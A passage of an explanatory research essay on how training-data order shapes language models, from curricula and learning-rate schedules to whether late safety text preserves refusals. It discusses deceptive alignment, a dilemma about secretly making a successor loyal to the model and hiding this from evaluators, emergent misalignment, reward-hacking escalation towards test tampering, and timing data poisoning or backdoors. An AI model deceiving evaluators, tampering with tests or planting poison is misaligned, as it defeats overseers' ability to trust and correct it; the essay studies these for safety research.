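The likely reason is that neighbours in the cycle come to have similar representations, so training on one article also lowers the loss on the articles shortly before and after it. Yang and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model with fast-changing and slow-changing weights. The fast weights fit each item immediately. The slow weights adjust an item's representation while the fast weights still suit the previous item, which gradually pulls neighbours together until the items form a ring. This explanation doesn't account for why the effect is stronger in language models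 than in image models.

A fixed order also gave Pythia-1B a lower average loss on whichever article came next, 1.03 against 1.51 with reshuffling. This doesn't mean that the final model is better overall. Anticipatory recovery needs repetition, so ordinary single-pass pretraining shouldn't produce it. A fine-tuning run that shuffles once and reuses the order could produce it, but the effect was slight when the researchers took one step per article.

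### Does early data mainly affect how durable a behaviour is?

These findings could be reconciled if late data determines a model's current behaviour and early data affects how quickly the model loses or regains it. Feng and colleagues' fixed-budget experiment fits this well, since late music text gave the best immediate loss and early music text gave the best retention.

Other evidence shows that the claim about present behaviour is too strong. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, early data improved the model immediately after fine-tuning, and early blur lowered an image classifier's final accuracy. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also survived clean post-training. A more accurate rule is that late data overrides earlier learning where the two conflict, but early learning can otherwise keep shaping behaviour, much as training the linear model on a task at 90°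 to the previous one leaves the previous one intact.

The claim about losing a behaviour has better support, but only for supervised fine-tuning of models with up to about a billion parameters. Durability also depends on more than timing. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, a model trained only once on the reasoning solutions lost nothing in the stress test, while the model trained on them repeatedly lost 72.9 points.

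There is much less evidence about regaining a lost behaviour. Savings show that a network can keep something useful after its answers go wrong, and *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that capabilities from pretraining often survive beneath fine-tuned behaviour and return after a little more training. But neither finding compares early with late exposure while holding the amount of exposure fixed. A direct test would be to train Feng and colleagues' models on music again after the chemistry stage and count the steps each needs to recover.

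## Do curricula change what a model learns?

Curriculum learning is the oldest attempt to improve a model by arranging its training data, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. On standard image benchmarks, putting easy examples first makes almost no difference to the final network. In language models, putting the best data last can help, but only if the learning rate is still high enough when training reaches that data. The most striking result in favour of ordering comes from a small network learning modular arithmetic, a task that suits fixed orders unusually well.

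### Easy examples first

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues popularized curriculum learning in 2009, when they reported that networks could learn faster and generalize better if trained on easy examples before hard ones. Later studies had mixed results, and some found that starting with the hardest examples helped.

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers for *When Do Curricula Work?* Like Bengio's, their curricula combined a difficulty score with a pacing function, which sets how much of the dataset the network can draw on at each point in training. A network might start with the easiest 20% of images and gradually gain access to the rest, so these curricula change more than the order of the examples. To separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of a growing dataset, they ran every pacing function with the easiest images first, with the hardest first, and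 in random order.

Wu and colleagues tried 180 pacing functions with each order on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Many of these curricula beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 attempts will usually beat an average by luck. For a fair comparison, they split 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and took the best group. No curriculum did significantly better than that group. The order also made little difference, and a random order had the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10.

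They also recorded when each network learned to classify each image. Under ordinary shuffling, networks with similar architectures learned the images in a similar order, and starting with easy images barely changed that order. Starting with hard images made networks learn them sooner, but their final accuracy was about the same.

Easy-first training helped when training was very short. The gain was clear with 1,760 updates (about five epochs) and larger with 352 (about one). With 352 updates, training on a random subset that grew over time also beat ordinary training, so part of the gain came from repeating a smaller set of images. *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (2021) reports a compatible finding in a mathematical model, where curricula sped up learning but had minimal effect on the final result.

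Easy-first training also helped by a wide margin when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100. But with 20% or 60% of labels scrambled, the best schedules never used the mislabelled images, so the benefit in those cases came from filtering the data and had little to do with the order.

LeDoux fairly objects that these curricula reshuffled the images within each stage, so any effect that depends on repeating a consistent sequence would have cancelled out. The results are strong evidence against easy-first schedules for ordinary image classification, but they don't rule out every useful order.

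### Sorting the text of a language model

Pretraining is more like the cases where curricula helped, because the model usually sees each text once and web text is noisy. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained over 200 language models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty. They recommend a curriculum mainly as a warm-up before ordinary training.

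Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, followed models for longer, up to 300 billion tokens. They cut the Pile into samples of 2,048 tokens and changed only the order of the samples. One curriculum sorted the samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, another by word frequency, and a third by the variety of verbs. The models had 14 million to 410 million parameters. At one billion parameters, they compared random order with the verb curriculum.

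In models with up to 160 million parameters trained in random order, the singular values of the output layer became concentrated in a few directions late in training, and the loss got worse after first improving. The sorted orders largely avoided both problems. The difference had mostly disappeared at 410 million parameters, and the one-billion-parameter runs gave no good reason to expect it to return in larger models.

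Elgaar and Amiri also fitted a statistical model that divides training into phases. Training went through the same phases under every order, and the main difference was how long each phase lasted. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because they fitted a single five-phase model to all the orders together, using runs of their smallest network.

Some specific abilities did change. Averaged over model sizes, the verb curriculum raised accuracy on one kind of "wh-" question by about 9 percentage points, although the largest model didn't benefit. The word-frequency curriculum lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. The direction of the ordering also mattered, since reversing the verb curriculum in a small model removed much of its accuracy advantage.

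It's hard to say what about the order caused these changes, because sorting by word frequency also put a lot of GitHub and Stack Exchange text early and a lot of web text late. Every model received the same samples, so the differences are still effects of order, but they may have little to do with linguistic difficulty.

### Saving the best data for last

Developers of large models more often order data by quality, using ordinary web text first and carefully chosen data last. As with poisoned data, late examples benefit from recency, but a falling learning rate reduces their effect. Suppose B is the high-quality source in the one-parameter example, so a final $\theta$ closer to 1 is better.

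| Schedule of 40 steps | Learning rate fixed at 0.1 | Learning rate falling linearly from 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps of A, then 20 of B | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 20 alternating pairs, A then B | 0.52 | 0.44 |

With a fixed rate, it's much better to save B for the end. With a falling rate, mixing B in throughout is slightly better.

Learning rate decay also conflicts with curricula in language models. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 30 billion tokens, sorted from lowest to highest quality. The sorted order clearly beat a shuffled one when the learning rate stayed constant. The advantage shrank when the decay was longer or the final rate lower.

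Keeping the learning rate high has a drawback, because small final steps average out the noise from individual batches. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that, for ordinary training, lowering the rate linearly to zero works better than the usual decay to a tenth of the peak. A developer who tunes the learning rate on shuffled data may therefore pick a schedule under which a curriculum has little benefit. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by lowering the rate only moderately and averaging the parameters of the last few checkpoints, which also reduces noise. Together with the sorted data, this raised average benchmark scores by 1.64% over shuffled data with standard decay. The comparison changes the data order, the decay schedule and the averaging at once, so the gain can't be attributed to order alone.

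*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tested how data order and the learning-rate schedule interact, using over 250 runs. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more tokens that included a fixed amount of mathematical text. When the learning rate fell throughout this second period, the model did better on mathematics if the mathematical text came early, mixed with web text. When the rate stayed constant, it did better if all the mathematical text came at the end. Kotha and Liang's finding that mixing in web text helps with a new task may therefore depend on the learning-rate schedule.

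Results were best when the learning rate stayed at its peak until well after the mathematical text began. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the start of the decay, the best decay covered only the last 10% to 40% of the period containing mathematical text. A smaller experiment in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gave a similar result. Adding extra curated data in the last 10% of training produced the best score when the rate had stayed high until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been falling gradually throughout.

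Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, developed a way to find the best position in training for a given set of data. They measure a finished model's loss on every batch it trained on and plot that loss against the batch's position in training. A dip in the curve marks a part of training whose data the model retained unusually well. They then trained ten models with 610 million parameters each, putting the same five billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. The best position for that text matched the dip. When the learning rate fell sharply 70% of the way through training, the dip came before that point, even though the ordinary training loss kept improving afterwards.

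A developer can estimate the curve in advance. AdamW includes weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so gradually reduces the contribution of earlier updates. With decay strength $\lambda$, update $i$ has a weight in the final parameters of

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda\prod_{j>i}(1-\eta_j\lambda)$$

This has the same form as the earlier expression for the lasting effect of a poisoned example, with weight decay in place of curvature. The researchers adjust the weights to account for early updates becoming less relevant as the rest of the model changes. In principle, an attacker who knew the training recipe could use the same estimate to choose when to insert poison, but these experiments tested only useful data.

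The best schedule for pretraining may not be best for the finished assistant. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that models pretrained without learning rate decay performed better after supervised fine-tuning than models pretrained with it. A developer who compares data orders only at the end of pretraining could therefore choose one that does worse after fine-tuning.

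### How GraB finds an order automatically

*GraB* (Lu, Guo and De Sa, 2022), short for "gradient balancing", computes the order of examples for each epoch from the gradients of the previous one, and every example still appears once per epoch. Unlike a curriculum, it doesn't need anyone to define difficulty or quality.

GraB starts by subtracting the average gradient from each example's gradient. The remainders sum to zero over a full epoch, but their running total can get far from zero during the epoch, pulling the parameters off course. A good order keeps the running total small throughout.

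Suppose eight examples each have a remainder of +1 or −1. GraB goes through them in their current order and labels each one "first" or "second". It keeps a running total, adding the remainders of examples labelled "first" and subtracting those of examples labelled "second", and picks each label to keep the total near zero. The next epoch starts with the "first" examples in their old order, followed by the "second" examples in reverse order.

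| Epoch | Remainders in order | Largest running total, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | + + + + − − − − | 4 |
| 2 | + + − − − − + + | 2 |
| 3 | + − − + + − − + | 1 |

In a real network the remainders are long vectors, and they are slightly out of date because the parameters have changed since the last epoch. Lu, Guo and De Sa still prove a better guarantee for GraB than for random reshuffling. After $T$ steps on $n$ examples, their upper bound on the average squared gradient shrinks like $T^{-2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the bound for reshuffling shrinks like $n^{1/3}T^{-2/3}$. The extra factor of $n^{1/3}$ is about 37 for 50,000 examples. These are worst-case bounds, so the practical gains may be much smaller, but GraB also outperformed reshuffling in experiments on images and text. *Coordinating Distributed Example Orders for Provably Accelerated Training* (2023) extends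 the method to training on several machines.

A simpler rule is to always pick the example that brings the running total closest to zero. On some sets of examples, though, this rule makes the running total grow in proportion to $n$, while a random order gives about $\sqrt{n}$.

GraB shows that a program can find useful orders without knowing anything about the task. But it makes each stretch of training more representative of the whole dataset than a random stretch would be, which is roughly the opposite of what Shumailov and colleagues' sorted batches do. Because GraB improves training by reducing the effects of order, its success doesn't show that a program could use order to teach a model something different. It also needs several epochs, which ordinary pretraining doesn't have.

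### An experiment where order decided the outcome

LeDoux's modular-arithmetic experiment is the strongest evidence that order can affect what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. A small transformer learned to add two numbers modulo 9973, so totals wrap around to 0 at 9973, as hours do on a clock. The network trained on 300,000 of the about 99.5 million possible pairs, or 0.3%, and LeDoux tested it on a million others.

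Four copies started with the same parameters and trained on the same pairs, once each per epoch. Only the order differed.

| Order | Arrangement of the pairs | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | By the remainder when the first number is divided by 99, then by the first number; the same every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| Fixed random | Shuffled once; the same every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
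| Fresh shuffling | Shuffled again every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by answer | By the correct answer; the same every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

Guessing would be right 0.01% of the time. The network with fresh shuffling memorized its training pairs but couldn't generalize to new ones. The network with sorted answers didn't even memorize its training pairs, because each batch covered only eight or nine neighbouring answers, so each update pushed the network toward answers that were wrong for the next batch.

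The two successful networks solved the problem with waves, as networks often do in modular arithmetic. A network can represent a number $a$ as the angle $2\pi Fa/9973$ on a circle, where $F$ is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around at 9973 because angles repeat after a full turn. Many frequencies can work, and combining several makes it easier to tell neighbouring answers apart.

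With the stride order, 101 was the strongest frequency in the network's representation of numbers by the third epoch. This frequency comes from the order, since 9973 divided by 99 is about 100.7. A wave with 101 cycles repeats every 98.7 numbers, so two numbers 99 apart fall at nearly the same point in the cycle. The stride order groups such numbers together, which probably makes consecutive updates reinforce the same wave. The network then added frequencies of 202, 404, 808 and so on.

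No individual pair contains any information about the stride. LeDoux also tried strides of 50 and 150, and the same calculation correctly predicted frequencies of 199 and 66. The frequency of 101 appeared with all six random seeds, even though each seed changed the network's starting parameters and training pairs. One of those six runs stalled at 20–25% accuracy, while the fixed random order succeeded with all six seeds. In the main run, the network trained in fixed random order first settled on a frequency of 2205, which was unrelated to the stride.

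The two successful networks therefore reached the same accuracy with different internal representations. Training order had changed how they solved the problem, which an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't show.

### Would this happen on other tasks?

LeDoux ran fresh shuffling and the sorted order with only one seed each. A gap between 0.30% and 99.5% is unlikely to be a fluke, but the result doesn't show that fresh shuffling could never work. The learning rate in the fresh-shuffling run had fallen 2,000-fold by the last epoch, so the network had little chance to improve by then.

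A fixed order also keeps the same examples together in the same batches every epoch. LeDoux didn't test the effects of grouping and sequence separately, which could be done by keeping the batches fixed and shuffling only their sequence. The distinction matters because regrouping examples caused most of the damage in Shumailov and colleagues' attacks.

The advantage was much smaller when data was plentiful. LeDoux repeated the comparison with addition modulo 97, training on 26.5% of all pairs. This time fresh shuffling worked too. The table shows the number of epochs each order needed, averaged over five seeds.

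| Weight decay | Fresh shuffling | Fixed random | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 253 | 230 | 230 |
| 0.05 | 437 | 381 | 390 |
| 0.01 | 1,776 | 1,206 | 1,375 |

The faster fixed order needed 9% fewer epochs with the strongest weight decay and 32% fewer with the weakest. LeDoux concludes that order matters most when the examples alone don't provide enough information for the model to generalize quickly. That is plausible, but the second experiment also used a smaller network and smaller batches, so the amount of data may not be the only cause.

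Cyclic arithmetic is also an unusually favourable task. Any fixed order of the numbers contains some mixture of waves, which the network needs to solve the problem, so even an arbitrary order can push it towards a working solution. There's no reason to expect the same of a random order of news articles or computer code, and LeDoux acknowledges that repeating an order may not be enough on other tasks.

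### What the 85% figure measures

LeDoux also reports that order accounts for about 85% of the "gradient norm", even under ordinary shuffling. This figure measures something much narrower than the effect of order on what a network learns.

To calculate the ordering share, LeDoux averaged the gradients over one epoch of training, then ran three more epochs from the same parameters, each with a new shuffle, to estimate a gradient that doesn't depend on order. LeDoux split the original average into a part along that estimate, called content, and a part at right angles to it, called ordering. The share is the squared length of the ordering part divided by the squared length of the original average.

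| Order | Ordering share | Final accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stride | 83% | 99.5% |
| Fixed random | 84% | 99.5% |
| Fresh shuffling | 87% | 0.30% |
| Sorted by answer | 89% | 0.01% |

The share is almost the same in every run, and slightly higher in the two that failed, so it can't explain why some orders worked and others didn't.

Order's 85% share of the squared length within each epoch is also a poor guide to its effect on the final parameters, because the ordering parts of different epochs can cancel. Suppose the content part has a length of 1 in every epoch and always points the same way. The ordering part then has a length of about 2.4. If fresh shuffling points it in an unrelated direction each time, then after 100 epochs the content parts add up to a length of 100, while the ordering parts add up to only about 24. Order then accounts for only about 5% of the squared length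 of the total.

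## Can the order of training shape a model's values?

In LeDoux's modular-arithmetic experiment, training two networks on the same examples in different orders gave them different internal representations but the same accuracy. If something similar happened with values, two language models could pass the same tests and still behave differently in situations the tests didn't cover. Training a small model on safety text at the very end of pretraining, rather than slightly earlier, preserved more of its refusals through later training, but there doesn't yet appear to be comparable evidence that order alone changes a model's broader goals.

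### How researchers measure values

A model's values are its stable tendencies to favour some actions or outcomes over others. Researchers can't observe them directly, so they use proxies.

| Proxy | What researchers record | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The share of harmful requests the model declines | Whether it also declines harmless requests, and how it acts when nobody asks for anything harmful |
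| Stated preferences | Answers to questions about personality, politics or ethics | Whether the answers match the model's behaviour |
| Choices in dilemmas | Which of two actions the model picks in a written scenario | What it would do in a long task with real tools |

Refusal is the easiest to measure. Lu and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if one of ten phrases, such as "I cannot", appears in its first 300 characters. A classifier based on the meaning of the whole reply gave the same result 97–99% of the time.

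Stated preferences are much less reliable, at least in small models. Lu and colleagues also gave their models questions to test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The models ranked differently depending on whether the researchers looked at the probability of each answer or at the answer the model wrote.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,174 dilemmas that Claude Opus 4.5 had written from texts about AI safety. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either follow the developers' specification or make the successor loyal to the model's goals and hide this from evaluators. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, with the two answers in both orders. The results show which action a model predicts an "AI assistant" would choose, but not whether the model would take that action itself. The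 study's 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for tests that could show this.

None of these proxies would detect a model that behaves well for strategic reasons. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes a model that performs well in training only because this lets it pursue other aims later. Such a model would refuse harmful requests and pick the approved option in every dilemma, so the experiments below can't show whether training order makes such a model more likely.

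### The argument and its weak points

The case that order could shape values has four premises:

1. Training on A and then B gives different parameters from training on B and then A.
2. Models that fit the training data equally well can have different values.
3. The order of the data can affect which of these models training produces.
4. The difference survives later training.

The bracket and the experiments on it show that updates don't commute, so their order affects the model's parameters. This is only weak evidence that order affects behaviour, because different parameters can compute nearly the same function, and shuffling makes most order effects cancel.

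Hubinger illustrates how equally good models can differ by describing a classifier that learns to separate blue examples of one shape from red examples of another. It could sort by colour or by shape and be right every time in training. Only a test with the colours swapped would reveal which rule it had learned. In a similar case, researchers trained an agent to collect a gold coin that always lay at the right edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right whether or not the coin was there.

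The coloured shapes also suggest an objection. According to Hubinger, networks in this situation always learn colour. So even if a second solution exists in theory, changing the order of the examples, or making any other ordinary change to training, may not lead to it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such alternative solutions in a language model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, training that also makes models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They tried a range of learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, hoping to find a solution with less of this broad misalignment. No run had clearly better alignment than another run and an equal or lower training loss. The apparent gaps between runs shrank as they evaluated the models on more samples.

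In that experiment, how well the model had learned the bad advice seemed to matter much more than the path training took. This counts against both the second and third premises. But Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate, not the order of the data, and tested only one model and dataset. All the examples also taught the same kind of bad advice. Order may have more influence when a dataset's sources teach conflicting behavior, as safety text and ordinary web text might.

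### High and low path dependence

Alignment researchers discussed a more general version of this question before most of the experiments were run. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If path dependence is high, small changes in training can produce models that generalize differently, and early interventions can have lasting effects. If it is low, training reaches much the same solution regardless of those details, so developers who want a different one have to change the data or the kinds of solution that training favours.

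If path dependence is high, developers could steer a model early in training and check halfway through whether they had succeeded. However, two companies with almost the same training recipe might get models with different values, and one company's safety results might not apply to the other's model.

Hubinger finds evidence for both high and low path dependence. The evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently, and that identical RL set-ups can succeed in one run and fail in the next. The evidence for low path dependence includes grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later converges on an exact general algorithm. Researchers have also estimated that gradient descent finds a particular function about as often as picking random starting weights until some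 fit the data. Hubinger leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both views plausible.

LeDoux's results make grokking weaker evidence for low path dependence, because the order of the data determined whether a network generalized beyond memorizing its examples and which frequencies it then used. LeDoux doesn't think order explains grokking in general, since grokking also occurs when a network trains on the full dataset at every step, which leaves no batches to reorder.

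A reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post suggests asking about path dependence separately for each training process, which seems right. Fine-tuning a small model on a few thousand examples may depend heavily on the path, while pretraining on trillions of shuffled tokens may not. If so, developers can partly choose how path-dependent training is by choosing the process.

Some of the debate concerns the order in which a model acquires abilities, rather than the order of its training data. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that much depends on whether a model becomes goal-directed before it understands its developers' intended goal, and that this dangerous sequence is unlikely. Developers may not be able to control the sequence by arranging the data, since in image classifiers, showing easy examples first barely changed the order in which the networks learned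 them.

### The same safety text, first or last

The most direct evidence for the third premise comes from Lu and colleagues. They copied OLMo-2-1B after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each copy on a different final 500 million tokens. One copy's final data included safety text that contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts. All copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of replies.

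After SFT, the copy with the safety window refused 88.2% of harmful requests and the copy with ordinary web text refused 89.5%. They also scored about the same on instruction following and general ability. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 percentage points in the safety copy and 32.2 in the web copy, even though the preference data was not designed to reduce refusals.

That comparison changes the content of the final window. To isolate order, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the safety text and the filtered web text, one window after the other. The table shows, in percentage points, how much refusal eroded on three sets of harmful requests during DPO.

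| Text before SFT | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Safety text only | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Ordinary web text only | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |

The model's refusal fell 15 points less on average when the safety text came last than when the same text came first. The copies with two windows had twice as much extra pretraining as the copies with one, so comparisons between the top and bottom halves of the table are only rough. Still, the copy trained on the safety text first did no better than the copy never trained on it, except perhaps by a point on XSTest.

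Lu and colleagues repeated SFT, DPO and the evaluation with three seeds. A gap in the same direction on all three benchmarks is unlikely to result from chance variation in post-training. However, they didn't vary the pretraining windows, so the experiment doesn't show how much the 15-point gap would change with a different shuffle of the text within each window.

Recency is the obvious explanation, because 500 million tokens of web text could have overwritten whatever the model had learned from the earlier safety text. But it isn't clear what that was, since the model's refusals after SFT looked ordinary. DPO changed the parameters of the safety and web copies by almost exactly the same amount, so the safety copy wasn't simply harder to train. Activity along an internal direction associated with refusal didn't cleanly separate the two copies either.

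Memorized refusal phrases alone probably don't explain the protection either. Another window of normative text, such as discussions of how AI models ought to behave, had more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Mathematical text and filtered web text didn't help, while synthetic educational text helped on some benchmarks. Lu and colleagues suspect that harmful scenarios combined with reasoning about them make refusals harder to erode, but they haven't shown this.

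The contrast between the safety and web windows also appeared with other kinds of post-training:

| Later training | Refusal lost, web window | Refusal lost, safety window |
|---|---|---|
| RL on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| RL on an arithmetic puzzle | 18.2 | 10.5 |
| DPO on votes by chatbot users | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| DPO on a different model, Pythia-1B | 25.3 | 10.5 |

In both RL experiments, the two copies learned the task equally well, so a difference in how much they learned can't explain the gap. These replications make the effect of the final window more credible, but they compare safety text with web text, so they don't repeat the test of order.

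*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* predicts that early tests will be more reliable when path dependence is high, because a model's properties persist. This result complicates that prediction, since the model's training history affected the outcome but the usual tests after SFT did not predict it.

### Does keeping refusals mean keeping values?

Lu and colleagues read their result as a change in how easily refusals erode, and explicitly not as a broad shift in values. Their data supports this caution. The copies showed no stable differences on questions about sycophancy and personality. A classifier that looked for harmful content in the replies found at most a weak difference between the safety and web copies, even though the safety copy refused more often.

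The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous. It seems to have kept a general habit of refusing, which would be a poor substitute for judging harm. This side effect may be avoidable. Pythia-1B kept more of its refusals of harmful requests after the safety window than after web text, while refusing harmless ones at almost the same rate (37.7% and 37.8%). However, the two Pythia copies started from different refusal rates after SFT, which makes this comparison less reliable.

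Scale is the other major limit, because all the models had about a billion parameters and the effect depended on the size of the window relative to earlier training. "Protection" in the next table is the refusal lost by the web copy minus the refusal lost by the safety copy.

| Earlier pretraining | Final window | Window as share of earlier training | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
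| 504 billion tokens | 500 million tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 500 million tokens | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |
| 49 billion tokens | 50 million tokens | 0.102% | Clear effect |
| 49 billion tokens | 5 million tokens | 0.010% | Near zero |

The first figure is slightly higher than the 8.2 points implied by the earlier results because it includes test prompts that overlap with the safety text. The effect at 504 billion tokens is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds. After 4 trillion tokens, both copies still refused almost every AdvBench request after DPO, so there was no erosion left to prevent on that benchmark.

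Final windows could still matter for large models despite the near-zero effect at 0.01%, because developers can choose larger windows. The largest run in the Olmo 3 family had 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, and 1% of that is 59 billion tokens, which is less than the family's midtraining stage. If the relationship holds at that scale, which nobody has shown, the content of an entire late stage could matter, but a few million tokens slipped in at the end would do very little.

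### When should safety training start?

Lu and colleagues moved a block of text within roughly the last 2% of pretraining. Sam and colleagues asked the broader question of when safety data should first appear. They introduced it to 1.7-billion-parameter models after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. Until then, the models trained on ordinary text that a filter had judged safe. For some models, the safety data included a special tag that marked harmful passages. A fourth group never received any safety data.

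With ordinary text generation, models that started at 20% or 60% were generally the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe before instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after fine-tuning on school mathematics, which can weaken refusals even though it contains nothing harmful. Starting at 20% then gave the best results.

The best starting point also depended on how the model generated its replies. SafeBeam, a method that relies on the tag, generates several candidate replies at once and drops those that seem likely to lead to the tag. It generally worked best when the tag had been in the data from the beginning, presumably because the model had more practice associating the tag with harmful text. But against an attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply, SafeBeam was more robust with a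 start at 20% or 60%.

Simple classifiers could separate safe from harmful text most easily using the internal activations of models that started early. Those models weren't the safest under ordinary generation, so a clear internal distinction doesn't guarantee safer behaviour.

Timing and amount still change together in these results, since a model that starts at 60% trains on the mixture with safety data for 240 billion tokens, compared with 600 billion for a model that starts immediately. Sam and colleagues reply that timing must matter beyond quantity, because more safety data didn't consistently give safer models. That doesn't follow, because a moderate amount could work best whenever the model receives it. The researchers could settle this by giving every model the same amount of safety data and changing only when it appears in training.

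### Text about AI, throughout or at the end

Tice and colleagues varied when in training a model saw documents about how AI systems behave. They generated news articles, stories, lectures and other texts in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts either well or badly. In the main experiment, these texts made up about 1% of a 550-billion-token pretraining run.

Without the added documents, the model chose the misaligned action in 45% of dilemmas. Documents about well-behaved AI reduced this to 9%, and documents about badly behaved AI raised it to 51%. The documents about well-behaved AI also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on a separate set of dilemmas that they didn't cover.

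The researchers then compared three schedules for the documents about good behaviour. One spread about 5.5 billion tokens through the whole run, another put about 500 million in midtraining, and the third put about 500 million in a short extra stage at the end. Before post-training, documents added later changed the models' choices most. After post-training with SFT and DPO, the model that received documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only at the end.

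Late documents produced nearly the same result with about a tenth of the text. This is useful for a developer who wants to improve an existing model without repeating pretraining. It is weaker evidence about order because the amount of text and its timing changed together. The researchers also trained only one model for each schedule, so the two-point gap could easily be noise.

When the documents about bad behaviour appeared throughout pretraining, the model ended up less misaligned after post-training than the model with no added documents. When they appeared late, they could produce an increase in misalignment that lasted through post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. If so, an attacker would do better to plant a small amount of such text late than a large amount throughout. However, the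 difference could also be due to the larger amount of such text used when it appeared throughout pretraining.

The 500 million tokens at the end were only about 0.09% of the run, and Lu and colleagues found little reliable protection at that share, so 0.1% isn't a general threshold. So little text may have been enough for Tice and colleagues because their documents were much closer to the behaviour they tested, with thousands of documents for each dilemma in the main set.

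### Does the difference survive later training?

The fourth premise holds in some cases. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, identical post-training didn't erase the effect of the documents about good behaviour. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on those documents chose the misaligned action in 9% of dilemmas, compared with 34% for the unmodified model.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught 1.7-billion-parameter models to pause after every hundred words or so and label the preceding text safe or unsafe. One version learned this habit in both pretraining and post-training, and the other only in post-training. Both versions kept the habit after fine-tuning on harmless data. After fine-tuning on harmful answers, the version trained on it only in post-training quickly lost it, while the other largely kept it.

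The more robust version also had far more practice, so early exposure isn't the only possible reason for its robustness. That robustness also depended on mixing a few of the original SFT examples into the harmful data and prompting the model to begin each reply with a safety label. Without these measures, the model complied with 79.5% of harmful requests after harmful fine-tuning, compared with 7.0% when they were used.

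Other results show that early effects can easily disappear. In Lu and colleagues' test of order, a single window of filtered web text removed most or all of the protection. That window used a learning rate of 0.0000745, about 150 times the rate used in DPO. Pretraining effects may survive post-training partly because post-training takes such small steps. If so, more intensive post-training could erase them. Tice and colleagues found that their documents about good AI behaviour did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data becomes broadly misaligned.

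### Can misbehaviour grow from one training environment to the next?

The order of training tasks can also matter because RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces. Suppose one environment rewards flattery and another would reward a model for tampering with its own tests. A model that never tampers gets no reward for tampering, so the second environment doesn't teach it to tamper. But if training on flattery first makes the model slightly more willing to cheat in general, it may tamper occasionally, and the second environment can then reinforce this. The opposite order might do much less harm.

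There is some evidence for each step of this account. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which fine-tuning on insecure computer code led a safety-trained model to give misaligned answers to unrelated prompts such as "I am bored". So bad behaviour learned from narrow training can spread to other situations. For the second step, poisoned rewards in PPO had almost no effect on a model trained on clean SFT data, but a large effect on bigger models whose SFT data had already taught them to give harmful answers.

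These experiments don't establish that a sequence of environments, each a little worse than the last, would lead a model from mild to serious misbehaviour. The insecure-code experiment has only one harmful stage, and the poisoning experiment has the same kind of harm in both stages. To show that the order matters, researchers would have to train models in the same environments in at least two orders, then compare them on a serious misbehaviour that none of the environments had rewarded.

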